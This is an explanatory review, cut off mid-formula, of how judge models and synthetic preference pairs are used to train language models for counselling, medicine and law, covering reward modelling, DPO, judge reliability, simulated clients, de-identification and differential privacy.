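# Reliability of judge models and synthetic preference data in sensitive domains

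## Preference data, judge models and why real examples are missing

Preference data record which of two replies to the same message is better. Developers use them late in training, when a language model already writes fluently but still has to learn which answers people want. People used to make all of these comparisons, but since about 2022 developers have given more and more of them to a second language model, called a judge model or judge, which scores or compares the replies. This practice is especially tempting in psychotherapy, medicine and law, where the conversations that would show a model what a good reply looks like are mostly confidential. It is also riskier there, because a judge's mistakes can end up in advice to clients and patients.

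In counselling, it can be unclear which of two replies a model should learn from. In one case, a client writes that they feel anxious whenever they have to make a decision. Fear of choosing wrongly or disappointing others leaves them stuck, and they want to learn to trust themselves. One reply praises the client's courage, asks what would happen after a "wrong" choice and what self-trust would look like, and then teaches an exercise called "3-4-5", in which the client pauses for three seconds, thinks about what matters most for four, and pictures acting on it for five. The other reply is much shorter. It asks where the fear of disappointing others comes from, suggests writing down pros and cons, and invites the client to recall a decision that turned out well.

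In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) print two replies from a test of their finished model and mark the longer one as better. They find it more empathetic and better tailored to the client. A counsellor might object that it gives a person paralysed by choices half a dozen more things to think about, and no reference book settles which reply is better.

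### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with two replies, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels only rank the replies against each other, so both may be excellent or both poor. Developers collect comparisons because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one from scratch, and qualities such as tone or safety rarely come down to a single correct response.

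One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each reply a single score. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in its place a layer that produces one number, the reward. To connect rewards with labels they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

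Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Suppose a reward model gives the longer reply to the anxious client a reward of 2 and the shorter one a reward of 1. The predicted chance that a rater picks the longer reply is the sigmoid of the difference, σ(1), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so a high reward on its own is no evidence that a reply is safe to send.

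Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. The penalty for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives its label. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the label favours the longer reply and 1.31 if it favours the shorter. The first label pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.27, and the second pushes them together with a strength of 0.73. So if the reward model already ranks this pair correctly, a wrong label pushes on the rewards almost three times as hard as a right one would.

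In the second stage of the classic procedure, reinforcement learning raises the language model's expected reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. For each reply, their method, DPO, takes the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, serves as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each update then makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected reply less probable, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

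The substitution is legitimate because the best solution to the older two-stage problem has a known mathematical form. Solving that form for the reward leaves one term that takes a great deal of computation, but it depends only on the prompt. Since both replies answer the same prompt, the term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as reinforcement learning and far simpler to run.

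Neither method has any way of checking the label. Whatever a rater or a judge marked "chosen" is, for the purposes of training, better.

### How models took over the labelling

Training from human feedback typically used tens of thousands of human labels, which were often private. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) replaced some of these labels with a model's judgments. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had a model write two replies to a prompt designed to draw out harmful content. They then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which reply was better according to a principle from a written list of roughly ten. The answers became preference data for harmlessness. The team kept its human labels for helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.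 The paper also warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions are made.

Others soon extended the idea. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, reported that AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on summarization and on both helpful and harmless dialogue. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, built a public preference set larger than open-source developers could have paid people to produce. It has 63,967 prompts, each with four replies from a pool of 17 models, and GPT-4 scored every reply. More recently, models have also begun to write the scoring criteria. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, includes prompts for having a model write a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for scoring a reply.

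Much of the confidence in judge models comes from one study. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding, collected answers from six models, and asked 58 people and several judge models to compare the answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Because GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as they agreed with one another, it looked like a fair substitute for them at a small fraction of the cost.

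The study had limits that matter here. Most of the 58 labellers were graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts because it considers them more skilled than average crowdworkers. The paper states that it "largely neglects safety", and it combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. Agreement was about 70% when the competing models were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was plainly better. Two competent replies to a distressed client are likely to resemble the closely matched case.

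### Why therapy, medicine and law are different

The first obstacle is access to real examples, because therapists cannot publish their sessions, hospitals have to protect patient records, and legal privilege covers what clients tell their lawyers. Zhang and colleagues built their dataset, PsyCoPref, from model-written replies, and they give the privacy of counselling sessions as a main reason. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of judge models in healthcare, describes two partial exceptions. One project used a freely available set of de-identified hospital records, and another scored 859 real text-based counselling sessions. But a discharge summary does not show how a good doctor answers a frightened patient, and the 859 sessions came from only nine counsellors.

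Access to real therapy transcripts would not solve the problem alone, because therapists differ in training and experience, and their replies vary in quality. Transcripts are not labelled to show which replies helped. A model trained to imitate a large archive of sessions would learn the weak replies along with the strong ones, so someone would still have to separate them.

Sorting them is hard without an answer key. Even in mathematics, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong solution as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, so the error came from seeing the answer under review. The failures dropped to 3 in 20 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference. This remedy works only for problems that have a solution. For the client who cannot make decisions, there is at best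 a range of defensible replies, and the closest thing to an answer key is the opinion of qualified people, which is slow to collect. In the hospital-records project, three clinicians needed 1,618 hours to check 13,290 statements against patients' files, even though the task was factual.

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 2023 finding holds for mental health and dietetics. They wrote 25 prompts on each subject, had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer every prompt, and asked ten clinical psychologists, ten dietitians and a GPT-4 judge to pick the better answer.

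| Agreement on the better reply | Mental health | Dietetics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judge with experts | 60% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 72% | 75% |
| GPT-4 judge with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Telling the judge to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field and lowered its agreement with lay people by the same amount. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training, because developers tune most models on the preferences of ordinary users and a judge inherits their taste. The study is small, with 25 prompts per field, so one prompt accounts for four percentage points and the 12-point shortfall in mental health amounts to three prompts. The judge model is also old by now. Still, the finding that a judge's agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with seems robust.

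Newer judges with narrower instructions have done better. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning in fields such as law, experts wrote criteria for each task, and the judges only had to mark whether a reply met each one. Over 101 tasks, the judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 agreed with experts at a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of about 0.60, while two experts agreed with each other at 0.59. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.54. The experts had already done the difficult part by deciding what a good answer must contain. A judge labelling preference pairs has to decide that itself in order to choose which of two replies is better overall.

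Some qualities are hard to assess with a checklist. Genovese and colleagues report that, across 1,080 answers to patients' questions, five open models, including Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, matched the experts' label on scientific consensus 98% of the time on average, but on empathy only 49% of the time.

### Reliability and validity

A judge can be unreliable or invalid, and the two problems have different remedies. It is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, for example when it is run again or the order of the replies is swapped. It is valid if its verdicts track the quality it is supposed to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) link random error to lower reliability and systematic error to lower validity.

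Suppose a judge model treats the more detailed reply as the clearer one. Given the anxious client's message, it picks the long reply on every run, whichever reply comes first. It is perfectly reliable, but if experienced psychologists would have picked the short reply, every verdict is wrong. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations often equated clarity with detail, whereas the psychologists wanted replies that a client could take in. One psychologist favoured a brief answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could cause needless worry.

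Consistent labeling errors do more harm in training than random ones, because a reward model learns them as it would any other pattern. Random errors mostly add noise to what the model learns.

Researchers usually validate a judge model by measuring its agreement with human labels, which is weaker evidence than it seems. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such agreement proves little unless the human labels are themselves sound, and they show that researchers handle the comparison loosely. For example, the human raters behind one popular summarization benchmark scored fluency from 1 to 5 using a written definition. Later papers tested judges against those scores using different scales and definitions, in one case with no definition.

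A second weakness is that labels can be predicted from the surface form of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers. These predictors matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set behind the 2023 finding, compared with about half for guessing. Part of a judge's agreement with those votes could therefore come from surface features alone.

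Chen and colleagues also measured both properties in the same judges, which had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They edited the claims so that some edits changed only the wording, which should have left the verdict the same, while others changed the claim itself enough that the verdict should have changed. Human annotators alone decided which edits were which. When seven judges were set to comparable levels of consistency, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of the wording edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score perfectly on the first test and zero on the second, and the paper proves that a result on one places no limit on the other. Rerunning a judge, or taking the majority verdict of several, can make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

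All seven judges were better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") than at noticing that it had become more certain. In a clinical reply, making a claim more certain would turn "this could be anxiety" into "you have anxiety". One psychologist in the study by Szymanski and colleagues called a reply harmful for much the same reason, because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. Chen and colleagues tested only scientific claims, so judges could miss such changes more or less often in clinical replies.

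## Getting prompts without using confidential records

Every preference pair starts from a prompt, which in counselling is a message from a client. Developers need many prompts. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 26,483 client messages to build PsyCoPref. Developers without access to clinical files can take messages from public websites, have a model reword real sessions, ask clinicians to write prompts, or have a model play the client. The resulting prompts all differ from what clients write in private, and some still expose the people the text came from.

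### Public questions and reworded sessions

CounselChat is a public website where people post questions about their problems and licensed therapists answer. The questions are real, and the people who wrote them chose to publish them. But people writing for strangers have reason to leave out the most private details, and they have to fit the whole problem into one message because the therapist cannot ask anything before answering. In a session, a client can begin with something as vague as "I'm not sure why I came" and explain the problem as the therapist asks questions.

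Few public datasets pair authentic or clinically grounded messages with replies from real counselling settings. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) searched for such datasets and had found three by May 2025. They assembled 10,000 exchanges from these, each with one message and one reply.

CounselChat is one of the three. Another, usually called Psych8k, comes from 260 counselling sessions. Its makers turned these into 8,187 entries, about 31 per session, and reworded them with ChatGPT-4, so the problems are real but the wording is partly the model's. Each entry holds one client message and one reply, so it does not show what the client said earlier or how they reacted to the reply.

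Badawi and colleagues count the last of the three, MentalChat16K, among the authentic sources but note that it includes some synthetic content. A developer who uses a mixed set like this has to track which entries are synthetic. Otherwise, a good result may only mean that the trained model responds well to messages written by another model.

### Prompts written by clinicians

Clinicians can also write the prompts themselves, which involves no real clients and lets them control coverage. For each condition, they can write messages at several levels of severity and vary how directly the client states the problem. These variations can reveal that a model responds well when a client announces a plan to end their life but misses the danger when the client only mentions giving their belongings away.

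Prompts written by clinicians are scarce, however, and reflect what clinicians expect clients to say. In *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025), four licensed therapists drafted 68 statements about emergencies such as threats of suicide, psychotic symptoms and domestic violence. Each statement was serious enough that a therapist in the United States would be legally required to stop and assess the danger. Sixty-eight prompts can make a useful test but are far too few to train on, and a set of clear emergencies leaves out the borderline cases that are hardest to judge.

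### Simulated clients

A language model can write client messages in any quantity. In *MedSynth*, Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 10,035 pairs of a medical note and a matching conversation between doctor and patient. They could not get real notes, so they started from descriptions of about 2,000 diagnoses that are common in American insurance claims. The dataset has about five pairs per diagnosis, so the less common conditions appear as often as the most common ones. The process also checks that the conversation covers everything in the note, although real patients forget things and hold things back.

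In psychotherapy, *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) started from questionnaires completed by 2,090 real people, some with major depression and some in a control group. The data covered age, education, family background and scores on standard depression and anxiety scales. Software turned the numbers into plain English, and two copies of a language model then held a conversation, one as therapist and one as client.

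To find out what the questionnaires contributed, the team generated a second set of conversations without them. Two psychotherapists rated samples of both without knowing which was which. The simulated therapist scored higher with questionnaires for six of the seven models. The simulated client's score hardly changed, averaging 6.4 out of 8 across the seven models either way. The client scale covered short utterances, hesitation, simple language and taking part in the close of the session, but not whether the client resembled the person who had filled in the questionnaire. The real data may therefore have improved the content in ways these ratings could not measure.

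### How simulated clients differ from people

The most consistent finding is that simulated clients reveal too much too soon. Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht (2026), in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training*, compared 64 practice chats in which a student played the client with 74 in which the model Mixtral 8x7B did, using the same case studies. A classifier sorted every sentence by its function. Students used 59% of their sentences to explain and clarify the problem, compared with 45% for the model. The model used more of its sentences to solve the problem (18% against 11%). Counsellors used 23% of their sentences to steer and structure the conversation with students, but only 12% with the model. The study is limited because Mixtral is an old model and the human clients were students playing a role.

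A comparison with people speaking for themselves supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) compared simulated clients with people recruited online who had talked to the same automated counsellor. Clients simulated from a written profile revealed up to 20% of its background facts in the first few turns, much more than people did. Their rate of statements with no basis in the profile was 0.55, against 0.07 for people, although the figure for people assumes that they describe themselves accurately. A simulator that controlled which parts of the profile were available to the model slowed the disclosures, but only reduced the rate of unsupported statements to 0.47.

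Simulated clients also get better too quickly. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared conversations in which seven models played depressed patients with conversations in which humans were the patients. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages dwelt on the problem with little reflection. The simulated patients had mostly moved on by about the third turn, and their positive messages were increasing by the fourth. The simulated patients also wrote longer messages with a wider vocabulary, and they resembled one another more than the human patients did. When 20 mental health professionals compared simulators in pairs, their preferences closely matched the benchmark's ranking (kappa of 0.82). The human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, because the team could not use clinical ones.

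A small number of real therapy sessions are available for comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, collected 76 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy from public video sites and compared most of them with synthetic sessions on the same problems. The real sessions varied far more in emotional intensity. The difference was smaller for the clients' words alone, and statistically significant in only six of ten comparisons. Clients whose sessions appear on video sites may also not be typical.

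Personality is another weak point, at least in older models. In *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built client profiles from public session transcripts and had models such as Llama 3 70B play them. The models reproduced the clients' problems and symptoms fairly well, but were less faithful to traits such as resistance toward the therapist.

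Some studies are more favourable to simulated patients. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), participants trying to tell virtual patients' replies from real ones recognised the virtual replies less often than they would have by guessing. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* compared chats with GPT-4 clients to real sessions from an online counselling service. It found different themes but no significant difference in mental and social language, though its small sample may have missed real differences. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found their clinical content close to that of human actors playing patients with respiratory complaints. The models still used too few fillers and hesitations and too varied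 a vocabulary.

These results are compatible if single replies are easier to imitate than the course of a conversation. For preference data, early disclosure is probably the more serious flaw. When a client has already explained everything, a judge has little reason to prefer a reply that asks a good question over one that gives good advice. Developers also cannot count on a judge model to flag unrealistic clients. Hoang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a judge's ratings of simulated patients ran opposite to experts' ratings.

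### Whether rewriting protects the people in the text

Records without names can still identify someone through a combination of the remaining details. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested this on published interviews. They ran an AI agent with web search on 1,250 transcripts and kept the 53 in which it had verifiably identified the interviewee. They then applied several protective methods to these 53 and had three models try to identify the interviewees again.

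Standard software that strips names, dates and other explicit identifiers left 26 to 40 of the 53 people identifiable, depending on the attacking model. An earlier method, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the text to stop another model from inferring personal attributes, left 10 to 12 identifiable. The team's own method first looks for details that could identify the person, then masks them and fills the gaps with safer wording. It left zero to seven people identifiable and kept roughly three quarters of the information that a researcher would want. The 53 were the hardest cases, and many therapy clients have less public information about them. But a relative or colleague may recognise a client without searching the web.

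*Anonpsy* (2026) examined that second danger in psychiatric case histories. Raters scored the risk of re-identification from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly link the text to a specific person. Histories that a language model had simply rewritten averaged 2.8, with a median of 3. Histories produced by a method that changed the details in a more structured way averaged 1.54.

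In law, the original document is often already online with the names removed, and someone can find it by searching for a distinctive phrase. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) found that when a small model, Qwen3-4B, rewrote whole documents without further guidance, it removed only 40–50% of the direct matches with the original. Giving the model a list of passages to rephrase could bring the share of phrases that still matched below 1%.

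So a model's rewording of a session is weak evidence that the client is anonymous, including in Psych8k. The privacy risk of fully synthetic text depends on the information used to generate it. MedSynth generated its conversations from descriptions of diagnoses, so there is no patient to expose. Vu and colleagues generated each conversation from one person's details. Their source data were already anonymous, but a dialogue that repeated an unusual combination of age, family and illness could still identify someone.

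### Differential privacy

Tests like these only cover the attacks that researchers thought to try. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds against any attack. It applies to a procedure that involves some randomness, such as training with added noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S:

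P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

One record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Ignoring δ, if an outsider thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain record is in the data, the output cannot justify raising that estimate above about 7%. If the initial estimate is 50%, the limit is 88%. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

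The guarantee covers one record, but a client may have several. For a client with two records in the data, the factor grows to e⁴, or about 55. For a client with 31, the average number of entries per session in Psych8k, the factor is so large that the guarantee offers no meaningful protection. To protect each client, a clinic would have to treat everything from that client as a single record.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) applies this idea to preference pairs. Its method, DPPrefSyn, needs a confidential set of pairs, so people must already have compared replies to private messages. The method learns their preferences and uses them to label new replies to public prompts.

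An embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers, first processes each prompt together with its chosen reply and then together with its rejected reply. Subtracting one list from the other shows in which direction the preferred reply differs. Gao and Yang assume that a reply's reward is a weighted sum of its features, r(x, a) = ⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ holds the features of prompt x with reply a, and θ the weights that one kind of rater gives them. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes:

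P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(⟨θ, φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)⟩)

Raters with similar tastes should therefore produce differences that point in similar directions. A private version of principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, reduces each list to 20 numbers to make the differences easier to group. A private clustering algorithm then sorts the pairs into five groups. Both steps add noise and use part of the total ε. When the total is 2, each step uses 0.25, leaving 1.5.

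Next, each group gets its own reward model with 20 weights. The loss is the usual one for reward models, but training limits how far any single pair can move the weights and adds noise to every update. Because each pair belongs to only one group, each group can use the full remaining 1.5.

In the last step, a language model (LLaMA-7B-chat in the main tests) writes five replies to each public prompt. The algorithm picks one of the groups at random, with larger groups more likely, and scores the replies with that group's reward model. The highest-scoring reply is labeled "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected". If their scores differ by less than 0.5, the algorithm drops the prompt. No confidential text enters the new pairs, and developers can train any number of models on them without weakening the guarantee.

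DPPrefSyn carries over the raters' preferences, but its prompts still come from public sources and have the same gaps. Gao and Yang argue that these gaps matter little because people's preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next. That is doubtful in therapy, where the right reply depends on the client. The psychologist who wanted a brief answer for a reader with possible obsessive-compulsive disorder might well want a fuller one for someone else.

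### Why synthetic pairs beat real ones

Gao and Yang tested the method on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, to imitate the preferred replies and then trained it further with DPO. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared the model's answers with the preferred replies in the test data. The table shows how often GPT-4o picked the model's answer.

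| Training data | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs, ε = 2 | 31.53% | 37.02% |
| Real pairs, no privacy | 31.98% | 38.72% |
| DPPrefSyn pairs, ε = 2 | 55.21% | 56.48% |

The synthetic data beat the real data they imitate, even when the real data had no added noise, mostly because LLaMA-7B-chat wrote better replies than those in the older dataset. The lead already appears in the first column, after the model had learned to imitate replies but before it had learned from any comparisons. DPO then added only 1.3 points with the synthetic pairs, compared with 5.5 with the real pairs at the same ε.

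A control experiment on another public dataset, OpenAssistant, supports this reading. At ε = 4, training on the real pairs gave a win rate of 6.12%, and DPPrefSyn gave 11.85%. When Gao and Yang replaced the real replies with ones from LLaMA-7B-chat, the first win rate rose to 9.52%, closing more than half of the gap. When DPPrefSyn was also restricted to the OpenAssistant prompts, its win rate fell to 10.39%, so its lead was less than one percentage point with the same prompts and the same model writing the replies.

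The advantage of synthetic pairs also disappeared when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the replies: a Qwen-3-4B model trained on them won 51.69% of comparisons, compared with 54.92% for real pairs at the same ε. When a stronger model wrote the replies, the synthetic figure was 86.52%. The 56.48% result on Anthropic-HH therefore reflects the choice of reply model more than how well the method preserves human preferences.

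Gao and Yang also tried to work out from the trained models which pairs had been in the private data. For models trained on DPPrefSyn pairs, the attack did about as well as guessing, even in a version of the method without noise. This is some evidence that synthesis alone stops this particular attack, though only the version with noise has a privacy guarantee. All the experiments used public, general-purpose datasets, and a model judged the results. Whether the method would preserve the preferences of therapists or doctors remains untested.

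### Where the judge may run

A developer with permission to train on patients' messages may still be unable to have a commercial model judge them. Most of the best-known judges, such as GPT-4o, run on their provider's servers, so every prompt they score has to leave the clinic. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) write in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, restricts sending patients' health information to external commercial servers. For their study of German hospital texts, they therefore considered only open-weight judges, which a hospital can download and run on its own machines. They used six, with between 24 and 235 billion parameters. The discussion of judge bias covers how well these models performed.

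Contracts can impose the same limit. Vu and colleagues used questionnaire data with no directly identifying information, but the terms of access still ruled out services such as OpenAI's. They instead ran open models on four of their own graphics processors, which took about three minutes per conversation. They did use outside models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as judges, because these received only the synthetic dialogues, not the questionnaires. This lets a clinic use stronger judges, provided that the dialogues do not identify the people whose questionnaires they are based on.

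Rewriting the text first still exposes the original if an outside model does the rewriting. Open-weight models can do much of this work locally. In tests by Li and colleagues, two Qwen3.5 models preserved slightly more useful information than GPT-4.1 at a similar level of privacy. But to find out which details were risky, their method first gave the transcript to another model that searched the web. A hospital that did this with a patient's words could disclose them in this step.

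## Generating replies, scoring them and forming pairs

A client's message becomes training data only after several models have answered it, a judge has scored the answers, and a rule has turned the scores into pairs. The choices at each step determine what the trained model can learn. Zhang and colleagues published the procedure and prompts they used to build PsyCoPref, a counselling dataset, which makes it a useful example.

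### From client messages to pairs

Zhang and colleagues gathered client messages from seven public sources, including CounselChat and Psych8k. They removed duplicates and messages shorter than 100 characters or longer than 1,000, which left 26,483 messages averaging 366 characters. Anxiety and depression are the most common topics. Only 529 messages, or 2%, fall under crisis and safety, which covers self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders.

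For each message, the team drew four models at random from a pool of 20. The pool ranged from open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters to commercial ones such as GPT-4o. Each model received the client's message and a short instruction to answer it as a professional psychotherapist.

GPT-4o then scored the replies. Each prompt contained the client's message, all four replies and one principle, with instructions to rate every reply from 1 to 5 in whole numbers and give reasons. The prompt described the replies as written by four different psychotherapists. There were seven principles, so GPT-4o gave 28 ratings per message.

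Specialists in social work and psychiatry helped write the principles. Four would suit almost any assistant: empathy, relevance to the client, clarity, and avoidance of harmful content. The other three come from counselling theory. A good reply should encourage clients to explore their own thoughts, support their autonomy and confidence, and fit their stage of change. For example, someone unsure about giving up alcohol needs help thinking it through, while someone who stopped months ago needs help avoiding a relapse.

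A reply's overall score is the average of its seven ratings. For the 23,192 training messages, two replies to the same message become a preference pair if their overall scores differ by at least 1. The ratings below are an invented example.

| Principle | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance to the client | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Clarity | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
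| Avoidance of harm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Self-exploration | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Autonomy and confidence | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Stage of change | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Overall score** | **4.57** | **4.14** | **3.43** | **3.00** |

Four replies make six possible pairs. A scores 1.14 points above C and 1.57 above D, and B scores 1.14 above D, so these three pairs are kept. The gaps between A and B (0.43), B and C (0.71) and C and D (0.43) are too small. The finished data therefore contain no preference between the two best replies, A and B. A model trained on such pairs learns more about avoiding weak replies than about improving good ones.

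The training set's 23,192 messages have six possible pairs each, for a total of 139,152 candidate pairs. The filter kept 34,329 of them, about a quarter.

For the test set, Zhang and colleagues used only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the four replies to each of 3,291 held-out messages, and again required a gap of at least 1. That left 2,324 pairs. For the other 29% of the messages, the two replies scored less than a point apart. The team chose the test messages at random, so a similar share of the training messages, about 6,800, probably contributed no pairs. The rest would then have contributed about two each.

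In the invented example, the test set would contain only A against D, the easiest of the six comparisons. A high score on such a test shows that a model can tell the best replies from the worst, but not that it can choose between two competent replies. The therapists who later checked a sample of the labels also saw only pairs that had passed the filter.

### How averaging can reward a dangerous reply

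Suppose a client with bipolar disorder writes that they feel well and have decided to stop taking their lithium. One reply is warm, clear and specific, and praises the client for taking charge of their own health. A judge might give it 5 on six principles and 1 on avoidance of harm, for an average of 4.43. Another reply is dull but harmless and gets 3 on all seven principles. The averages differ by 1.43, so the pair passes the filter and the dangerous reply gets the label "chosen".

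The filter also prevents the data from correcting this mistake. No reply can score above 5, so none can outscore the dangerous reply by a full point. The dangerous reply can therefore enter the dataset as "chosen" but never as "rejected".

A single principle can change the average by at most 4/7, or 0.57, so two replies whose ratings differ only on harm never form a pair, even if one gets 5 and the other 1. Such pairs would most directly teach a model what makes a reply unsafe.

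How often this happens depends on how strongly the ratings are correlated. Raters often let their general impression of a text influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. A judge with a strong halo effect would rarely give a reply one very low rating and six high ones. Each PsyCoPref prompt covers only one principle, which probably weakens the effect and makes mixed ratings more likely. Developers can check for the problem before training by counting the chosen replies that have a low rating for avoiding harm.

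The obvious remedy is to change the weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the weights should ideally depend on the clinical case. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) also used equal weights for a Chinese preference dataset on university subjects, but noted that a medical application might put correctness first.

But weights are a clumsy way to enforce a minimum standard. Let harm have a weight of w while the other six principles keep a weight of 1. The dangerous reply then leads the dull one by:

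(12 − 2w) / (6 + w)

With w = 1, this is the original gap of 1.43. Once w exceeds 2, the gap falls below 1 and the pair drops out of the data. At w = 6 the two replies tie. The dangerous reply becomes "rejected" only when w reaches 18, where harm accounts for three quarters of the overall score. At that weight, two equally safe replies could form a pair only if one got 5 and the other got 1 on all six remaining principles.

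A veto is more direct. The developer can rule that a reply rated 1 or 2 for avoidance of harm is never "chosen", whatever its average rating. To teach the model about safety as well, the developer can pair each failing reply with a passing one and label the failing reply "rejected", even if their averages are close.

A veto relies on a single rating, so one mistake by the judge is enough to trigger it. If the judge treats any frank question about suicide as harmful, the veto would teach the model to avoid the subject, which could be dangerous for a client in crisis. It makes sense to run the harm rating several times or with a second judge, and to have clinicians read some of the vetoed replies.

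Developers can also keep a separate label for each principle. Jin and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each dimension and setting the weights later, during reinforcement learning. A clinic could then give harm more weight for crisis messages without rescoring any replies. Keeping the labels separate takes more work, and replies often tie when rated in whole numbers on a single principle. The approach also suits reinforcement learning better than ordinary DPO, which needs one verdict per pair, so developers using DPO must combine the principles first.

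### Who should write the replies

A varied pool of models gives the judge real differences to score. Jin and colleagues went further than PsyCoPref by having 65 models answer every prompt. Since 65 replies make 2,080 possible pairs, they sorted the replies into five clusters of similar texts and kept one from each, always including GPT-4's, which left ten pairs per prompt.

Generating replies with several models has a drawback, because the chosen and rejected replies then tend to come from different models and differ in many ways unrelated to quality. *More is Less* (2025) found that replies from several models improved results on general tests but made models less safe after DPO. Safety was worst when a stronger model such as GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies and the model in training wrote the rejected ones. Safety was much better when the model in training wrote both. The paper attributes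 this to chosen and rejected replies from different models being easy to tell apart, so that a model can learn superficial cues instead of what makes a reply safe.

The mathematics of DPO shows why such cues matter. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the update for a simplified model whose preferences are a weighted sum of a reply's features. If φ holds the features of prompt x with reply y, and v holds the weights, one training step on one pair changes the weights by:

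ηβ σ(−β v·δ) δ, where δ = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

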